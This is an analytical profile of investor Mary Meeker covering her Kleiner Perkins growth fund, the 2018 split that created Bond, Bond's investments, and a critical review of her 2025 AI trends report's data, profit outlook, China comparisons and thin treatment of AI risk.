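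Meeker told Sellers (2010), in *Why Morgan Stanley’s Meeker is moving to Silicon Valley*, that Kleiner's partners had "swarmed" her at a gathering of chief executives that September. She said she had come to see herself as "a proactive thinker" in "a reactive world", since an analyst has to worry daily about how a distant crisis will move her stocks. In 2012 she told *Wired* that she had always wanted to invest, which fits Elkind's account of why she went to Salomon. Marinova adds a financial motive, since banks could no longer reward analysts for deals, whereas venture investors keep a share of the profits.

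A growth fund buys stakes in private companies that already have products and customers. An early-stage fund buys in sooner and pays far less, but most of its companies fail, and a few big winners have to make up for the losses. For example, Kleiner's early-stage investors turned down the stock-trading app Robinhood at a valuation of $61 million, and again at $250 million. In 2018, with Meeker as sponsor, Kleiner joined a round that valued the company at $5.6 billion, about 90 times the first valuation. By then Robinhood was an established business, but most of the gain had gone to others.

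Meeker's team invested in companies including Square, DocuSign, Spotify, Waze, Facebook, Snapchat, Slack and Uber, and raised a third fund of $1 billion in 2016. Kleiner told its investors that the growth fund had multiplied its money by 2.4 as of late 2018. Marinova calls this stellar for a growth fund, and it beat a riskier early-stage fund that Kleiner had raised at about the same time. It was less impressive compared with the stock market, as the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose about 2.5-fold between the end of 2010 and the end of 2018. That comparison is slightly unfair to Meeker, because a fund invests its money over several years and so has less time to earn a return.

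### Praising companies the firm owned

In the 2012 deck, Meeker presented Waze, an app that builds maps and traffic reports from its drivers' phones, as the modern replacement for the paper map in the car. Kleiner had bought a stake in Waze the previous autumn. The deck also featured Square, Spotify, Path and Klout, all of which Battelle had listed in 2011 as Kleiner investments. Two other companies with slides were Lending Club, which arranged loans between individuals, and DocuSign, the electronic signature company. News that Kleiner was investing in Lending Club came a week later, and Kleiner invested in DocuSign in July. Meeker joined the boards of Lending Club and DocuSign.

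On the last slide she disclosed that Kleiner "owns significant equity positions in certain of the companies" in the deck, but she didn't name them, so her audience could not tell which slides were about her firm's investments.

This was probably less harmful than the conflicts of the dot-com years, because she gave no ratings and ordinary investors could not buy shares in most of these companies. But publicity from Meeker could help a startup attract customers, employees and its next investors, and her firm gained directly if the share price rose. The slides may well have been sincere, since investors naturally put money into the companies they find most interesting, but she could have disclosed the holdings by adding one slide.

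### The split of 2018

On September 14, 2018, Kleiner announced that its growth team would leave to form a separate firm. Meeker took three partners with her: Mood Rowghani, Noah Knauf and Juliet de Baubigny, who had helped recruit her in 2010. Kleiner told its investors in an email, reprinted in Axios' *Kleiner Perkins is splitting up* (2018), that companies were staying private longer and growth investing had become more global, so the two teams had less and less in common.

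Marinova, who spoke to more than 20 current and former employees, investors and others, describes a power struggle. In 2017 Doerr hired Mamoon Hamid from the venture firm Social Capital to lead early-stage investing. Hamid started attending the growth team's meetings and offering to help find deals, which Meeker's team saw as meddling. He also wanted to assure founders that Kleiner's growth fund would finance them later, and Meeker would not promise that. Partners shared in the profits of each other's funds, and once the growth fund did well, its members asked why so much should go to colleagues who had contributed nothing.

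Doerr, Hamid and four other partners wrote to *Fortune* that the split had been mutual and that "there is nothing more complicated to the story than that" (Doerr, Fushman and colleagues, 2019, *Letters*). But they did not deny any of the particular quarrels, and Quartz's *Mary Meeker is leaving Kleiner Perkins to run her own fund* relayed a Recode report that the two sides had differed over which deals to pursue and how to run things. The two explanations are compatible, because teams that no longer need each other have more reason to fight over shared profits.

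Meeker's group separated from Kleiner gradually. It kept managing the three Kleiner growth funds, and the firms agreed to continue sharing some of their profits. The new firm also got a preferred chance to invest in Kleiner's most successful startups.

### Bond

Meeker and her partners called the new firm Bond and raised $1.25 billion for its first fund in 2019. A second fund of $2 billion followed in March 2021, and a third of $2.5 billion in April 2022 (Primack, 2022, *Bond Capital, the growth equity firm co-founded by Mary Meeker, raises $2.5B*). There seems to be no public report of a fourth.

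Bond's first investment was in Canva, an Australian company whose online software lets people design posters and presentations without training. According to Marinova (2019), Bond was one of several investors in a $70 million round that valued Canva at $2.5 billion. In August 2025, a sale of employees' shares valued it at $42 billion. Bond also led a round for Ironclad, which makes contract management software, and co-led one in early 2021 that valued the warehouse robot maker Locus Robotics at $1 billion, according to All Global News.

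Bond's worst known investment was Byju's, an Indian online tutoring company. In June 2020, when lockdowns had closed schools and demand for online lessons was soaring, Bond invested at a valuation of about $10.5 billion. Byju's reached a valuation of $22 billion in 2022, then ran into trouble over late accounts, heavy debts and unpaid bills. It entered insolvency proceedings in 2024, and its founder said that year it was worth nothing.

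Canva and Byju's were both growing fast when Bond invested, so growth alone could not have told them apart. Because Bond does not publish its returns, these two results can't settle how well it has done overall. Gains from one company like Canva can cover losses on many others, depending on how much Bond put into each. The later funds call for caution because Bond raised its second near the top of a boom in technology prices and its third just as prices were falling.

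### Why the decks stopped

When she left Kleiner, Meeker told Chapman (2018), in *Mary Meeker Ditches Kleiner Perkins to Start Her Own Firm*, that she would keep publishing the yearly report. She did so once, in 2019, and does not appear to have explained publicly why she stopped. The pandemic is one likely reason, as it forced the Code conference to skip 2020. Running a new firm must also have taken much of her time, and there was less to report once half the world was online and growth had slowed.

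In April 2020 Bond released *Our New World*, which Meeker (2020) called an "informal note" on the trends visible in the first weeks of the pandemic. Her next report, in 2024, covered AI and American universities. Primack, in *Mary Meeker wants AI and higher education to be partners*, noted with some surprise that it was only 16 pages long. In May 2025 she returned to reports of several hundred pages with a survey of AI.

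## What did her 2025 report say about AI, and how well does it hold up?

Meeker's main claim in her 2025 report was that AI is spreading faster than the internet did. Most of the trends she charted have continued, but several of her comparisons overstate how fast AI spread, and her main user count was probably not reached until about six months later. She was also much less confident that AI companies would make money than her slide titles suggest.

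Bond published *Trends – Artificial Intelligence* on May 30, 2025. Meeker wrote it with her colleagues Jay Simons, Daegwon Chae and Alexander Krey. According to Splunk's *Internet Trends in 2026*, she had returned to *USA Inc.*, her study of US government finances, two months earlier. The AI report began as a handful of data points and, in the authors' words, "turned into this beast". Like the older decks, it is mostly other people's data, with few forecasts.

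### Faster than the internet?

On page 55, Meeker and her colleagues report that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in April 2025, eight times as many as 17 months earlier. ChatGPT already had about 100 million users at the start of that period, in November 2023. It took 29 months to reach 800 million from its launch in November 2022.

The report's figure of 800 million weekly users came from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a talk in April 2025. OpenAI had announced 500 million at the end of March and did not announce 800 million until October. The growth was real, though, and OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

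Their other striking chart, on page 56, compares how long the internet and ChatGPT's phone app took to have 90% of their users outside North America. The internet took 23 years, counting from 1990, while the app reached that share in its third year. The authors warned that they had counted only the app, that people in China and Russia could not get it, and that the third year was not over.

A bigger problem with the chart is that 90% of internet users already lived outside North America by 2012, according to figures on the same page. A free app that launched worldwide in 2023 and was equally popular with internet users everywhere would have had more than 90% of its users outside North America from the first day.

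Meeker and colleagues knew that AI had a head start. They wrote on page 21 that it builds on the existing internet, and on page 2 that 5.5 billion people were already connected. A fairer test is to divide the users by the people who already had the equipment, at about the same age. The Web became free for anyone to use in April 1993, and the 1996 report by Meeker and DePuy supplies the figures for the end of 1995:

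| | Web, end of 1995 | ChatGPT, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Months since public release | 32 | 29 |
| Users | 9 million | 800 million |
| People with the equipment | 144 million PC users | 5.5 billion people online |
| Users as a share of these | 6% | 15% |

ChatGPT was almost 90 times ahead of the Web in raw numbers, but only about two and a half times ahead as a share of possible users. Even that lead depends on the estimates used. Nielsen's 1995 count of 17.6 million would put the Web at 12%, and OpenAI's own count of 500 million would put ChatGPT at 9%. PC owners also had to pay for a modem and a subscription, while ChatGPT was free. But OpenAI counts weekly users, which is stricter than the 1996 definition of two or three times a month. AI has certainly reached far more people far sooner, but it is less clear that it spread faster among people who could use it.

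### Weak spots in the data

On page 20, the report says ChatGPT reached 365 billion "annual searches" in two years, while Google took eleven. The authors got this figure by multiplying about 1 billion queries a day by 365. But a chatbot query can be a follow-up question or a request to shorten an e-mail, so one task may take ten queries. The billion a day was also the rate in December 2024, after the number of users had tripled in a year, so the total for 2024 must have been well below 365 billion.

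Some charts don't measure AI and would have looked much the same if nobody had used the AI products they were meant to illustrate. For Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, Meeker and colleagues plotted Amazon's retail sales in North America. For TikTok's AI advertising tools they plotted visits to TikTok's website, and for Apple's AI features they plotted sales of the iPhones that can run them.

Meeker and her co-authors asked ChatGPT what AI can do now and what it will do in five and ten years. They printed its three lists, clearly labeled, on pages 31, 33 and 35. A chatbot's forecast of its own future is mostly a blend of what people have already written, and nobody can ask it for the data behind the forecast. The report does not give Meeker's own view of what AI will be able to do in 2035.

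The oddest mistake is on page 11, under a chart of world economic output over the last thousand years. The report defines the chart's unit, "GK$", as "Gross Knowledge Dollars", an informal measure of what an idea might be worth to a business. GK$ actually stands for Geary-Khamis dollars, named after the statisticians Roy Geary and Salem Khamis, which economists use to compare output across countries and years by what money can buy. The invented definition sounds like a chatbot's work, though nothing in the report confirms that. The mistake doesn't affect the chart, but evidently nobody who knew the data read the note. The authors also wrote on the last page that they took no view on the accuracy of their sources, a significant disclaimer for a report made up largely of charts.

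### Will anyone make money?

Meeker and her colleagues were more cautious about profits. They reported that six US companies (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) spent $212 billion in 2024 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. That was up 63% in a year. For Amazon, the total includes only its cloud division, AWS. On page 174, where they counted all of Amazon, four of the six companies add up to $228 billion.

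They also noted that AWS's capital expenditure fell from 27% of its revenue in 2013 to 4% in 2018, after it had built its first wave of data centers. By 2024 it was back up to 49%, and they asked if it would fall again. It has shown no sign of falling. Alphabet reported that its capital expenditure rose from $52 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025, and Amazon reported a rise from $83 billion to about $131 billion. Their combined spending rose 64%, almost exactly the pace that Meeker had called unprecedented.

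OpenAI was the clearest case of costs exceeding revenue. By the estimates charted on page 173, it took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $5 billion on computing alone, leaving it $1.3 billion short before salaries. The news site The Information, the chart's source, had also reported that OpenAI's projections implied a $14 billion loss in 2026. The report links to that article but leaves the projection out of the chart.

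The report explains the losses well. Training a leading model costs more every year, and the cost of the largest is heading into the billions. Rivals soon match the model's quality, so customers can switch to whoever is cheapest, and prices fall. The companies that make general-purpose models therefore look like "commodity businesses with venture-scale burn". This passage appears on page 130 and again, nearly word for word, on pages 184 and 185.

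Meeker and her colleagues wrote that the cost of running an AI model had dropped 99.7% per token (about three-quarters of a word) in two years, but the underlying chart shows the price customers pay per token. A company can lower its price without lowering its cost by selling at a loss to win business. The drop also applies to models about as good as the first ChatGPT. In May 2025, the most expensive models still cost $40 per million tokens of output at OpenAI and $75 at Anthropic, according to the report's price list.

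The authors expected total spending on AI to rise even as each use got cheaper. They cited the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

As grounds for hope, they listed companies that had succeeded after heavy losses. Amazon lost $3 billion over its first 27 quarters as a public company, Tesla burned through $9.2 billion by 2018, and Uber burned $17 billion between 2016 and 2022. This is the weakest argument in the chapter, because all the examples are survivors. A better guide to the odds is the finding in Meeker's own 2012 deck that about 2% of technology IPOs had created nearly all the wealth. She did quote the investor Alasdair Nairn's warning that technologies that need huge capital expenditure often disappoint early investors even when they succeed.

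AI sales have grown very fast since the report. Meeker and colleagues estimated OpenAI's revenue at a yearly rate of $9.2 billion in April 2025, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had passed $20 billion by the end of that year. The survey *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as the year before.

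Investors have not lost patience. The four private model companies on page 176 had raised about $95 billion in total, while AI investment in the United States came to $286 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). But whether AI will be profitable is still an open question, and Meeker's doubts have held up better than her comparisons with the internet. In November 2026 a long-running Stanford study concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

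### China and the open models

The authors thought the other threat to profits came from open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and especially from Chinese ones. Their main example was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It scored 93% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, compared with 95% for a model OpenAI released the same month.

They titled a chapter "DeepSeek Rose Quickly", which is accurate, but their figures on page 295 suggest that the initial surge was already fading. Downloads of its app fell from 34 million in February 2025 to 18 million in April. The app had 55 million monthly users in April, about a tenth of ChatGPT's 530 million, although the data for China are incomplete.

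Meeker and colleagues described Chinese models as catching up in quality, based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Chinese models have stayed close but have not caught up. In 2026, Stanford HAI listed the best US model at 1,503 points and the best Chinese one at 1,464. A 39-point lead on the Arena's scale means voters prefer the US model about 56% of the time, a difference most users would hardly notice.

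Meeker thought much more than market share was at stake. She and her colleagues wrote on page 8 that leadership in AI could bring geopolitical leadership, "and not vice-versa". They compared the contest to the space race and gave a good example of how quickly a lead can vanish: Japan had 9 of the 30 most valuable technology companies in 1995 and none in 2025. They called Washington's turn towards treating technology as a national interest "a welcome adjustment", and mentioned export controls and efforts to bring chip production home. Near the end they quoted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, at length on why the United States should get other countries to adopt American AI quickly. Smith may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the argument because Microsoft would sell much of that AI.

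### Her view of the risks

Meeker and colleagues gave the dangers of AI two pages out of 340. Page 50 is mostly an excerpt from the 2020 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The excerpt begins with benefits, such as cures for disease and an end to menial work, then lists risks including autonomous weapons, surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and cyberattacks. Page 51 is a single quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization, but could also be the last.

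Meeker and her co-authors wrote that Russell and Norvig's views "still hold true", but the report's excerpt from the pair's textbook stops before the textbook's discussion of how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. This is the problem of alignment, making sure that an AI system pursues what its makers intend, and the report contains nothing on it. The omission is hard to reconcile with page 93, where Meeker and her co-authors described artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, as increasingly within reach. They added that its effects would depend on "safeguards and deployment frameworks", but did not say which ones. They made no proposals for regulating AI companies.

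Instead, they hoped on page 8 that competition, cheap computing, wide adoption and thoughtful leadership would create enough fear and respect to produce "Mutually Assured Deterrence". The phrase adapts the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. They did not explain how this would work for AI. Even if it did, deterrence only restrains people who are considering an attack. It would not prevent an accident or stop a system that its makers could not control, and the race that is supposed to create the deterrence gives both sides a reason to take less care.

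Meeker and her co-authors also quoted an investor's line that "Statistically speaking, the world doesn't end that often". This is a good joke and sensible advice about stock market panics, but it is very weak evidence about a new technology, because people can only look back on a history in which the world didn't end.

### Reception

Early reviewers were friendly. Vaughan-Nichols (2025), in *Tech prophet Mary Meeker just dropped a massive report on AI trends*, praised her ability to spot trends early and counted more than 50 uses of the word "unprecedented". Many of those are in slide titles that repeat from page to page. The AI Economy's *10 Charts That Define the AI Boom, According to Mary Meeker* called the report "a whopper of a read". *AI Market Trends in Charts and Graphs*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, did pick out the chart in which OpenAI's revenue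 trails its computing costs.

Meeker does not seem to have published a 2026 edition. The nearest equivalent may be *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which lists robots and the booming use of models among the year's main themes. Meeker had covered both. Benaich also invests in AI companies, but he makes predictions every year and grades them the next. Meeker's report would have been more useful if she had done the same.

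### Bond's own investments

On the last page, Meeker and colleagues named 19 companies that Bond's founding partners had backed, and disclosed that the firm "owns or has owned significant equity positions" in some of the companies in the report. This was an improvement on the 2012 deck, which named none. But the list reads like an advertisement, and readers can't tell from the slides themselves which companies are Bond's. At least seven of the 19 have slides of their own: AlphaSense, Applied Intuition, Canva, KoBold Metals, Meta, Spotify and VAST Data.

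Some of these slides present the companies more favorably than the data require. For VAST Data, which makes data storage software, the report charted lifetime sales, which can only go up. For KoBold, which uses AI to look for metals, it compared the company's rate of discoveries with the mining industry's, using KoBold's own figures. It listed AlphaSense, which sells financial research tools, among software companies that are "Growing Very Quickly". AlphaSense's revenue had risen 2.8-fold in two years, while revenue at Harvey, a legal software company in the same group, had risen sevenfold in fifteen months.

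The list was also incomplete. PipeSeed, a site that tracks startup funding, lists Bond among the 2024 investors in Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, and Carbon Robotics, which makes a machine that kills weeds with lasers. The report praises Physical Intelligence on page 324 and gives Carbon Robotics a slide, but neither is on the last page. Bond had backed at least three of the seven companies with slides in the chapter on AI in the physical world.

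The timing was sometimes close. Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, raised $600 million on June 17, 2025, and PipeSeed lists Bond in that round too. That was 18 days after the report, so the partners were very likely discussing the investment while they wrote the slide. Bond joined a $500 million round in ElevenLabs, whose AI voices appear on page 46, in February 2026, according to the funding database Raising.fi. That was eight months after the report, so the partners may have admired the company before they considered investing.
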